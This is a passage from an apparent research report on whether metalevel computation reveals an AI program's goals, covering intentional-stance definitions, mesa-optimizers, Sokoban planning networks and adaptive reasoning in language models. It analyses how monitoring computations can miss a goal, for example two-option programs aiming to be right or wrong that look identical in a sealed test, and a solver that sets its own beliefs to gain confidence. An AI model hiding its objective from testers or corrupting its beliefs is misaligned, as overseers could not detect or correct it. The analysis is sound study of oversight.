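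But Orseau and colleagues point out that if the observer ignores running time, a device description can consist of a goal and a general procedure for finding the best policy, instead of a table. The procedure has a fixed length, so the device description is never much longer than the agent description. They therefore consider penalising slow descriptions. But then almost everything might look like an agent, because their method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of an agent's goal.

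Assuming that planning takes no computation is especially strong for a metalevel policy, because an observer who wants to predict the program's next simulation from its goal has to solve the metalevel problem, which is often harder than the original one. The description is short, but nobody may be able to use it for exact predictions. Observers can still make rough predictions, about as precise as those people make about one another. For example, they can predict that the program will stop once one option is far ahead and will not simulate an option that has no chance of winning.

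Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method. First, when a system has only a few possible behaviours, the description of its policy is already so short that stating a goal can't shorten it, as happens with the 16 tables. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so it may count something as an agent when it is optimal by accident, like the rock that happens to fit a pipe. The optimal policy in the three-computation example has the same form as a best-of-three tennis match, where the players skip the third set if one of them has won the first two. A programmer who copied this rule from tennis without knowing the cost or the reliability would have written an optimal metalevel policy by luck.

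The objection about accidents is much weaker in larger problems. A policy would almost never match 69 billion entries by luck, so a match would be strong evidence that some process had selected the policy for its results. The match would not show which of several equivalent rewards that process used.

### One counter, several minds

Some researchers ask which beliefs and goals are consistent with how a system works, instead of which description predicts best. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines an *interpretation map*, which assigns to each physical state of a machine a belief about some hidden variable. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is the one Bayes' rule gives. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) uses the same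 idea to connect Bayesian reasoning with control theory. Its stated aim is to find out what a physical system must be like for us to say it has a Bayesian prior.

Virgo and colleagues stress that the choice of interpretation is partly up to the observer. In the three-computation example, suppose the program stores only how many results it has seen and how many more of them were 1 than 0. If the observer takes the simulations to be 80% reliable, the program's beliefs are the usual ones. But every other reliability also gives a consistent interpretation of the same counter.

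| Reliability attributed | Belief that W is 1 after one result of 1 | After two | A desire that then explains the computations and the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.941 | a right pick is worth 1, a computation costs 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.692 | a right pick is worth 1, a computation costs 0.03 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | none that concerns only W, the pick and the cost |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.059 | a wrong pick is worth 1, a computation costs 0.05 |

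In the last row, the program believes that its simulations usually point to the wrong answer, and it wants to be wrong. After two results of 1, it therefore picks "1", as would a program that trusted its simulations and wanted to be right. No observation of their computations and picks could distinguish the two programs, so consistency with behavior alone doesn't exclude the last row. Dennett's method does, because it involves attributing the beliefs a system ought to have, and the simulations are in fact 80% reliable.

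Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, call a system an agent, relative to an interpretation, if its state corresponds to consistently updated beliefs about the hidden state of a POMDP and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. They don't count a system that only updates its beliefs as an agent, because it has no goal and no actions to pursue one with. They note that the standard solution to a POMDP, which stores a belief and selects the optimal action for it, meets their definition.

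The optimal metalevel policy also meets Biehl and Virgo's definition. The counter by itself is a Bayesian reasoner. Together with the rules for computing, stopping and picking, it solves a POMDP in which W is the hidden state, the results are the observations, and the reward is −0.05 for each computation and 1 for a right pick. Biehl and Virgo consider only endless problems in which later rewards count for less, but the best policy is the same if each step reduces the value of later rewards by 1% and nothing happens after the pick. Their definition doesn't depend on the program's history, so a fixed table is an agent under it but not under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

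A POMDP of this kind suits the accuracy and payoff rewards. To attribute a desire for confidence, the observer has to treat the program's own record of results as the state that the reward depends on. The definition permits this too, so the observer can still attribute any of the three desires. But the definition excludes programs that only approximate Bayes' rule, as most real programs do.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only the machine's behaviour, not its internal state. They pair a system with a *teleo-environment*, an imagined environment with a success signal, and count the system as rational if it maximises the probability of succeeding at least once. The three-computation example fits this definition if the program succeeds at the end with probability (score + 0.15)/1.15, where the score is its payoff minus its computing costs.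 This probability increases linearly with the score, so the best policy doesn't change.

Their framework changes how beliefs update. Since only one success matters, a rational system should act as if it had not yet succeeded, even if it probably has. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded and would need action A to succeed again, and a 10% chance that it has not succeeded and needs action B. It should choose B, because its action matters only if it hasn't succeeded. This makes no difference to the three-computation program, which can't succeed until it picks.

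The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some teleo-environment. The proof uses an environment in which any departure from the policy destroys all chance of success. One can therefore always say that a deterministic program computes as it does because it believes it will fail if it does anything else. McGregor and colleagues conclude that behaviour may not distinguish agents from non-agents in the way Orseau and colleagues hoped.

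That conclusion is right for their method, which treats all interpretations equally. They say that it can't rank interpretations and that this one would rarely be useful. But Orseau and colleagues rank interpretations by length, with shorter ones higher. A teleo-environment that punishes every departure from a table of 69 billion entries has to contain the table, so it would rank far below a one-line goal. In the three-computation example, it would rank only slightly below, because the table is short.

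McGregor and colleagues mention another limitation that is more serious for programs that compute. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Their framework can't represent this, because both beliefs describe the same situation. Much computation consists of deriving such consequences from what the program already has in memory. The framework can describe a program that is uncertain about a hidden bit, but not one that has the whole chess position in memory and hasn't yet worked out who is winning.

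### Three pillars

Bengio and colleagues give a narrower criterion in their 2025 proposal for Scientist AI. They divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent they are. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. *Goal-directedness* means preferring one environmental outcome to another, all else equal. They argue that dangerous agency requires all three, so removing one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI.

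They describe goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry. Before a system has a goal, nothing favours an outcome over its opposite, so having a goal involves an arbitrary choice between that goal and its negation. In their view, a classifier that puts double weight on one class involves such a choice, while an ordinary classifier does not. They also say a system needs a persistent internal state to record which goal was chosen.

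The optimal metalevel policy has narrow affordances of its own, because it can only run a computation or stop. It has some intelligence, in the sense that it uses limited resources well to gain knowledge. We can test whether it is goal-directed by replacing the program's goal with its negation and checking whether the optimal policy changes.

### Opposite goals, same computations

Suppose a program has two options and, after computing, picks the one with the higher expected utility given the results. If we reverse the sign of every utility, which reverses the program's preferences, but keep the cost of computing the same, the optimal policy for choosing computations does not change.

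The proof starts from the fact that the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them:

max(μ₁, μ₂) = ½(μ₁ + μ₂) + ½|μ₁ − μ₂|.

Calibrated beliefs don't drift on average, and neither do the expected utilities based on them, so the expected sum is the same under every policy. If S is the state in which the program stops, N the number of computations and c the cost of each, the policy's value is

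V = constant + E[ ½|μ₁(S) − μ₂(S)| − c × N ].

Reversing the signs changes the constant, which no policy can affect, and leaves the distance between the options as it was. Both programs therefore rank all policies in the same order. The argument works from any state, so they also agree on what to do after each result. (If there is no limit on the number of computations, it is enough that the utilities are bounded.)

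In the three-computation example, the reversed program loses 1 for a right pick and nothing for a wrong one. Each value in the original table falls by 1, so the first computation is worth −0.22 instead of 0.78, and guessing is worth −0.5 instead of 0.5. The program still runs two simulations, and a third if they disagree, but then picks the less likely answer. Similarly, someone who wants a convoy to cross the stronger of two bridges would carry out the same inspections as a saboteur who wants it to cross the weaker one.

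The computations therefore show how much is at stake, as in the adaptation test, but only the act shows which outcome the program pursues. MEG also gives a goal and its negative the same score, but that is a property of the measure, whereas here the two programs actually run the same computations. By Bengio and colleagues' criterion, the choice of computations in such a problem expresses no preference between a goal and its negative. The program has to store which of the two it has, but it could do so in a single bit that it doesn't use until it acts.

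The negation test gives a different result for a goal about beliefs. A program rewarded for confidence runs two or three simulations, but one penalised for confidence stops at once. The policy therefore favours confident beliefs, even in a problem where its computations don't favour either outcome. This may not count as goal-directedness, because the word "environmental" in Bengio and colleagues' definition seems to exclude a preference about the program's own beliefs.

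The result also requires that the program can choose its act to suit its goal. Suppose the code forces the program to report whichever answer it considers more likely. A program that wanted to be wrong would then run no simulations, since each one would tend to make its report more accurate. Bengio and colleagues intend to restrict Scientist AI similarly, so that it can answer only with the best estimate of a probability. The computations of a system restricted this way would provide more evidence about its goal.

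### A weight on one answer

For the classifier with double weight on one class, suppose a right pick is worth 2 when W is 1 and 1 when W is 0. Under the policy given by backward induction, the program stops and picks "1" if the first simulation points to 1. If it points to 0, the program runs a second simulation, and a third if the first two disagree. By the proof above, a program with both utilities reversed would run the same simulations. We can infer from the simulations that more is at stake when W is 1, but not whether the program wants to be right.

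The computations do distinguish this program from one that puts double weight on the other class, which would check results of 1 more carefully than results of 0. In a later description of Scientist AI, Fornasiere and colleagues say that holding a goal requires a choice between it and "plausible alternatives to it (such as its negation)". Whether the same computations count as a sign of goal-directedness therefore depends on which alternative one considers.

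The uneven policy skews the program's answers toward "1" even if its reports are honest. The program's beliefs are calibrated, and it always ends by picking the answer it considers more likely. But it picks "1" in 58% of cases, while W is 1 in only half of them. It is wrong 23% of the time when W is 0 and 7% of the time when W is 1. The imbalance comes entirely from which results it chooses to check.

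In the design Fornasiere and colleagues describe, a *generator* proposes hypotheses and directs attention to relevant facts, while a separate *estimator* gives the probabilities. They hold only the estimator to a strict standard of neutrality, reasoning that it can judge whatever the generator produces. The metalevel choice of what to examine would probably fall to the generator. Even if the estimator gave the right probabilities for the evidence it had, a generator with a preference could still influence how often the system makes each kind of mistake. Choosing which hypotheses to examine requires no intervention in the world, so the generator could have this influence even if, as Fornasiere and colleagues say, the system would have no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening.

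### Three options can reveal the goal

With more than two options, the computations can show which outcome the program wants. Suppose one option is worth 0, another is worth 0.9, and a third is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The program can find out the third option's value before choosing. If it doesn't, it would take the option worth 0.9. If it does, it gets 1 half the time and 0.9 otherwise, which averages 0.95, a gain of 0.05.

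With the signs reversed, the options are worth 0, either −1 or 1, and −0.9. Without looking, the program can expect at most 0. If it looks, it gets 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so looking gains 0.5 on average. If looking subtracts 0.1 from what the program gets, the reversed program should look but the original should not.

The proof fails with three options because computing can change the middle expected utility on average. With two options, the highest and lowest expected utilities add up to the total, which computing can't change on average. Adding a third option makes their sum the total minus the middle value. In the example, the middle value is 0 before looking. Afterwards it is 0.9 if the uncertain option turns out to be worth 1, and 0 if it turns out to be worth −1, for an average of 0.45. This is the difference between the two gains, 0.5 − 0.05.

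A program looking for the best option should investigate the options that might be best, while one looking for the worst should investigate those that might be worst. With only two options, both programs should investigate in the same way. In Go, which usually offers many moves, an observer who saw only which moves a program simulated could probably tell whether it was trying to win or lose.

Optimal metalevel policies thus don't all get the same result under Bengio and colleagues' criterion. A program that answers yes-or-no questions may perform the same computations for opposite goals, while the computations of one that chooses among many plans will usually reveal its preference. Monitoring a system by checking which questions it investigates would therefore work best on planning problems and could fail completely on the simplest questions.

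### Does the stance matter for risk?

jbkjr proposes that we ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, given what we know about it, instead of debating whether it is one. This is a reply to the objection that a method that finds beliefs and desires in thermostats may be too permissive to tell us anything about dangerous AI. A length penalty like the one Orseau and colleagues use makes the question more precise and excludes goals that merely restate the program's behaviour. The penalty doesn't help us choose between payoff, accuracy and confidence, which are about equally short, or between a goal and its negative, which differ by a minus sign.

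The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made a different objection in a comment under jbkjr's essay. Shah mostly accepted the stance as an account of what people mean by agency, but denied that it could support an argument about AI risk. Such arguments predict that a system will do something new and catastrophic after its release. Even if the stance has predicted the system's behaviour so far, that doesn't explain why it should continue to do so in a situation unlike any observed before. Shah thought the argument would need other support, such as details of how the system works, evidence from trends, or an analysis of what kinds of solution training tends to produce.

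jbkjr replied that we could require an attribution of beliefs and desires to keep predicting correctly in new situations. Finding one that does would take assumptions about the system's internal structure, but these would explain why the stance works, not replace it as the meaning of "agent". Shah agreed with this.

The two-option result supports Shah's point. Suppose developers test two programs, one that aims to be right and one that aims to be wrong, in a sealed environment. They record every computation but discard the final picks because nothing depends on them there. The two records would look the same however long the test ran, and an observer could explain both equally well by a desire to be right. The programs' first real picks would show that this explanation is false for one of them.

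jbkjr's requirement would improve the test, since it would favour trying problems with three or more options, or cutting the link between the act and its outcome, where different desires lead to different computations. But a program might have one goal for the problems in the test and another for problems it has not yet met, and no set of trials can include every situation that matters. If the only difference between two programs is a stored bit that neither has used yet, an observer has to look inside them to find it.

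## Whether the machinery inside searches for a goal

Some definitions of agency consider only how a system works, not how it behaves. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it runs no search, so it is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it is.

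Hubinger and colleagues worried that training might produce a program that is itself an optimizer. They call such a program a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*, which may differ from the reward used in training. They distinguish both the mesa-objective and the reward from the *behavioral objective*, the goal an observer would infer from the program's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They offered theoretical arguments but no examples, because they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

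### One policy, four programs

At least four kinds of program could carry out the optimal policy in the three-computation example:

- A short rule. Keep track of which answer is ahead and by how much. If the lead is two, stop. If three results are in, stop. Otherwise, run another simulation.
- A stored table with the next step for every situation.
- A solver that runs the backward induction before each step and takes the step with the higher value.
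- A neural network trained by trial and error on the payoff.

All four then pick the answer that is ahead, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them solve the problem. But the rule and the table are not optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues state that a model which stores the correct output for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer, and that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The solver is an optimizer because it compares possible steps using a stored payoff and cost. The network might have learned any of the other three methods or a mixture of them.

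We therefore can't tell whether a program searches just by knowing that it is optimal. A program can also search without being optimal. For example, one that follows the myopic policy searches one step ahead but earns less than the table, which doesn't search.

Larger programs may also search in one sense and not in another. A Go program that simulates games and plays the most successful move searches through moves for one that wins, but it may choose each simulation by a fixed formula. It would then be an optimizer with an objective about the game, by the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, even though it doesn't search when choosing computations. The three-computation example has hardly any search over acts, since it has only two options and a simple comparison at the end, so the question there is mainly about the search over computations.

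Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training would favour a program that searches. Training supplies a total of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Producing a program that can supply x bits of its own takes f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over N situations that each need a different policy. Each situation then gets

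(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose P is 100 and producing a program that supplies 10 bits uses 60 of it. With four situations, storing answers gives each one 25 bits and searching gives each 20. With 100 situations, storing gives each 1 bit and searching gives each 10.4. The three-computation example has four situations, so it favours storing, while the problem with 69 billion belief states strongly favours searching. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

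They also expect pressure for short programs to favour search, and pressure for fast programs to work against it. Pressure for speed is unavoidable here, because the problem arises from the penalty on computing. If the designer also penalised the solver for its own lookahead, that penalty would have to be less than 0.03 per problem for the solver to beat a program that always runs one simulation. The solver could never beat the table while the problem stayed the same.

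### A learned formula and a flowchart

Callaway and colleagues built a method that falls between the table and the full solver. Before subtracting its cost, a computation is worth at least the gain from running it and then stopping, and at most the gain from learning everything. Their program scores each computation by taking a weighted average of these two gains and a third, the gain from perfect information about only the relevant part of the problem, such as the one city that a tornado simulation concerns. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program runs the computation with the highest score and stops when no score is positive. They train it by trying different weights and keeping those that produce the highest average reward.

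In the three-computation example, the third gain is the same as the second. With equal weights on the other two and the ordinary cost of 0.05, the scores are:

| Probability of the likelier answer | Gain from one more result | Gain from perfect information | Score | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.35 | compute |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.05 | compute |
| 0.941 | 0 | 0.059 | −0.02 | stop |

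This is again the optimal policy, and any weight on perfect information between 0.25 and 0.85 would produce it. The formula correctly rates the second simulation as worthwhile without a two-step lookahead, because perfect information would still be quite valuable at a belief of 0.8.

Callaway and colleagues' method also works well on problems too large to solve by hand. For choices among two to five options with up to 24 simulations, it earned 0.6535 on average, 99.1% of the optimum. The myopic policy earned 0.60, and a standard deep reinforcement learning network earned 0.58 despite training on more than five times as many problems. In a planning task where the program could uncover rewards along branching paths before choosing one, the method reached 98.4% of the optimum on trees small enough to solve exactly.

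This program meets the literal definition of search because it goes through a list of computations and picks the one that scores highest. Its learned weights only set how much to trust two estimates, one too low and one too high, so they contain no goal. The goal enters through the gains, which the program calculates from the expected utility of the best-looking option. One can read that quantity as either confidence or payoff.

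Researchers have also removed the search from a learned policy. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) presents a method called AI-Interpret, which collects examples of what a learned metalevel policy does and groups similar ones. It then looks for the largest set of groups that a simple, high-scoring rule can describe. The rule is a list of alternatives, each a combination of yes-or-no conditions. For the three-computation example, it might be "compute if fewer than two results are in, or if there are two and they disagree". Skirzyński and colleagues turned such rules into flowcharts, and people who followed the flowcharts planned better in three large experiments. In a fourth, the flowcharts helped more than training people with feedback on their performance.

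The flowchart may reproduce only part of the original policy, since the method can leave some groups out. Even so, it would be odd to say that the flowchart pursues a goal. The learning method that produced the policy did search, and the person following the flowchart presumably has a goal.

### Language models that learn how long to reason

Language models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and each word, or part of a word (a *token*), takes computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained models to reason only when it helps. Their reward for a piece of reasoning is

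log p(right answer | question and reasoning) − log p(right answer | question) − γ × length,

where p is the probability the model itself gives to the right answer, and γ sets the penalty per token. For example, reasoning that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.8 gains 0.47 before the penalty.

This is what this report calls an accuracy reward, with a logarithmic score, so a model can't earn it by becoming confident in a wrong answer. De Sabbata and colleagues sampled four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with an above-average reward for that question, and trained the model to imitate them. They repeated this for five rounds. The second term of the reward is the same for all four samples, so it doesn't affect which ones are kept. Training therefore selects for a high final probability for the right answer and a short text.

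The models wrote 23–32% fewer tokens than models trained with an earlier method that keeps any reasoning leading to a right answer, and their accuracy was about as good or better. De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to adapt to a question's difficulty or just to write less. They called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller model wrote 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones (72 versus 145), compared with 34% fewer under the earlier method. For the larger model, the difference was 36% under both methods. So only the smaller model provides evidence that this reward teaches more adaptation than selecting for right answers does.

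None of this shows that either model searches. Calculating the reward requires knowing the right answer, which the model doesn't have when it works on a new question, so it can't be calculating the reward as it goes. It may have learned to estimate whether more reasoning would help or to recognize easy questions, and the token counts are consistent with both.

Later work has the same ambiguity. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) describes a model trained with a length penalty that is heavier on easy problems. The model spends only 21% of its tokens on the easiest half of the problems. In a metalevel decision process, the penalty for a computation is the same on every problem, and the optimal policy computes less on easy ones because further computation would not help. In *Just Enough Thinking*, the designers made the penalty itself depend on difficulty, so short answers to easy problems are weaker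 evidence that the model weighs the benefit of more reasoning against the penalty. In *Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026), the model's first token selects no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. This cut the average response from 4,796 tokens to 2,811. The choice is easy to observe, but the model makes it before any reasoning has shown how hard the problem is. The optimal metalevel policy uses early results to decide how much to compute.

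Other systems decide as they go. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, for models that repeatedly revise their own output, the best policy compares the output's quality with the same threshold in every round when returns diminish and certain other conditions hold. A program can follow that policy by storing one number. A single threshold also happens to work in the three-computation example, although its returns don't diminish. Computing whenever the belief is below 0.9 and a simulation is left gives the optimal policy.

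Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, observe that De Sabbata and colleagues improve a model's existing reasoning without adding a component to monitor it. Oh and Gobet propose adding one but report no experiments. Two systems from September 2026 separate the choice of computations from the reasoning. *MetaCtrl* (2026) uses a controller that keeps reassessing whether further reasoning is worthwhile, and *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly chooses which piece of work to do next. The second system improved results for three leading models on four benchmarks in every matched comparison at the main budgets. Separate components are easier to inspect, but a language model asked to choose the next computation might do so by search or by habit.

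Tests with a shared budget give better evidence, because the best allocation depends on what each problem is worth. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026), models saw a whole exam at once, with the points for each question, and failed to ration a fixed number of reasoning tokens across it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites work by Fan and colleagues showing that models respond only weakly to point values in such a setting. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave six models sets of six problems with a shared budget, and the models allocated tokens according to the order of the problems rather than their worth. Given which problems each model could solve alone, and at what length, a better division of the same budget would have produced 1.16 more correct answers on average. At one of the two budget levels, dividing the tokens equally beat the models' own allocation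 for four of the six models.

A program that searched for the highest-scoring allocation would not do this. The results suggest that these models, which were current in August 2026, mostly chose how much to compute by habit, however much they searched within a problem. Training might change that. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) trains models on sets of three problems with a shared budget, so the reward depends partly on dividing the budget well.

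### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

A network that nobody designed to plan is a better place to look for a learned search. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the kind of network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban and walks in loops to gain time. It has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure, yet it solved 99% of test levels. Guez and colleagues asked whether a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly should count as planning. They chose to judge by behaviour, looking for a network that copes with new levels, learns from little data and improves with extra thinking time.

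Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network's internal activity instead. They require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. To find plans, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read this activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether and in which direction the player would next step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would next leave it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted moves formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the player had to stand still for five steps.

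A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added activity meaning "never" to the squares of the short route and activity meaning the right direction to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the player took the long route in 90–99% of cases, compared with about 30% with random changes of similar size. The same kind of intervention on the route of a box worked in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% for random changes. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them consists mostly of examples where it seems to drop a bad route for a better one.

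*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the plans arise. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid the size of the board. In 59 of them, called *path channels*, high activity on a square means roughly "a box (or the player) will move in this direction from here". Erasing the contents of these channels lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

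The connections between channels extend the plans. If a box will move right from one square, they activate the next square to the right. This amounts to part of a model of how the game works. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different starting points.

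Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that there are mesa-optimizers that act in an environment. The network generates routes, rejects bad ones and chooses among the rest, and the targets on the board determine which routes survive. It is less clear whether the network *explicitly represents* an objective. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activity in the path channels doesn't fall with the length of a route. The network prefers short routes because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. The step penalty is therefore reflected in how quickly routes connect and doesn't appear as a quantity that the network weighs.

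The network's plans are about boxes and targets, so its search is directed at the world, not at the choice of computations. None of the channel groups that Taufeeque and colleagues label represents the value of thinking longer, although 21 channels remain unlabeled. On present evidence, the network searches over actions, and a learned habit may determine when it gains time for that search.

Evidence from language models is thinner. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid, and could decode a rough map with the positions of the player and the goal. The model's activity held more information about the layout and later moves before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. This fits a model that turns a map into a plan and a plan into an action. But the model may not use the decoded map to choose its moves. Even in the Sokoban network,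 Taufeeque and colleagues found that probes gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan, and that changing the path channels directly controlled the player better than using the probes did.

### What would show that an objective is about beliefs

If researchers found a search over computations inside a network, they would still need to know what it was searching for. Hubinger and colleagues describe a program trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals would produce the same behavior in training. It is just as hard to tell whether a search over computations aims at confidence or payoff when the program's beliefs are calibrated.

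Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, a language model that could answer a multiple-choice question or abstain. They compared its internal activity on 25 questions where it was confident with 25 where it was not, and added the difference to its activity on new questions. The model abstained less when they boosted its confidence and more when they suppressed it. In all four models they analyzed, confidence predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

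To measure confidence in this experiment, they sorted questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. The added activity may therefore have discouraged abstaining directly, as well as making the model surer of its answer. A statistical analysis attributed most of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answers, but that shift would occur whether the activity discouraged abstaining directly or only made the model surer.

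Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only that the decision depends on a belief, without identifying the objective. In the three-computation example, raising the stored belief from 0.8 to 0.95 after one result makes the program stop under all three rewards. A program rewarded for being right uses its confidence to decide when to stop, just as a program rewarded for being confident does.

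More useful experiments would leave the belief unchanged and make the two changes from the adaptation test inside the program, without retraining it. If the program represents each option's payoff, researchers could edit that representation to make the payoffs equal, which should stop only a search for payoff. If it separately represents how well the simulations track W, they could edit that representation so that the program treats the results as unrelated to W, while leaving its rule for updating beliefs unchanged. Only a search for confidence should then continue.

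These experiments require a program that has such representations. The four-line rule stores a lead and a number of results, but nothing about payoffs or reliability that anyone could edit. Nothing inside such a program determines whether its objective concerns beliefs or outcomes. We can only ask that question about the person or process that wrote the rule.

### Searching over thoughts or following a procedure

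AI safety researchers have debated whether it makes sense to say that a predictor pursues accuracy. The debate began with the observation that a learning agent seems to need a protected part that forms its beliefs. If the agent could adjust that part to suit its goals, it could persuade itself that all was well. But with that part protected, the system looks like two agents, one maximizing utility and the other maximizing accuracy.

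The objection was that this description makes the predictor sound more like an agent than it is. An ordinary predictor follows a fixed procedure that happens to make its beliefs more accurate. It doesn't compare possible changes to its beliefs and choose the one with the highest expected accuracy. The researcher who had raised the problem agreed, and redescribed the system as an agent built on machinery that isn't an agent and that improves its predictions step by step without planning ahead to improve them.

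The critic also said that some reasoning involves search. Someone solving a difficult integral tries different manipulations until a sequence works, whereas finding one's way around a room doesn't take that kind of effort. Both sides accepted that very capable systems would probably need to search over steps of reasoning. The difficulty is allowing this search without letting the system's other goals corrupt its beliefs. Another participant compared a person's beliefs to a pocket calculator, a tool that needn't share its owner's goals, but added that goals must still have some influence because they determine which questions are worth the effort.

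The rule, the table and the flowchart follow a procedure, and so does Bayes' rule, which updates the beliefs in every version of the example. The solver searches over steps of reasoning in the full sense, and the formula of Callaway and colleagues does so in a limited sense. When language models are trained to reason economically, the training process searches over ways of thinking, but the models' poor results with shared budgets suggest that they mostly follow a procedure themselves.

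The metalevel decision process separates the two parts by design, so the policy chooses which simulations to run but can't choose what to believe about the results. Suppose we remove that protection by adding an operation that sets the belief to 0.99 in favour of "1" whatever the evidence, and that also carries a penalty of 0.05. A solver that searches for confidence and can predict the operation's effect will use it at once, because it scores 0.94 instead of 0.78. A solver that searches for accuracy or payoff will ignore it, because an answer chosen that way is right half the time and scores 0.45. The protection is therefore essential if the objective is confidence, but a solver whose objective is to be right will leave its beliefs alone without it, provided that it can predict what changing them would do.
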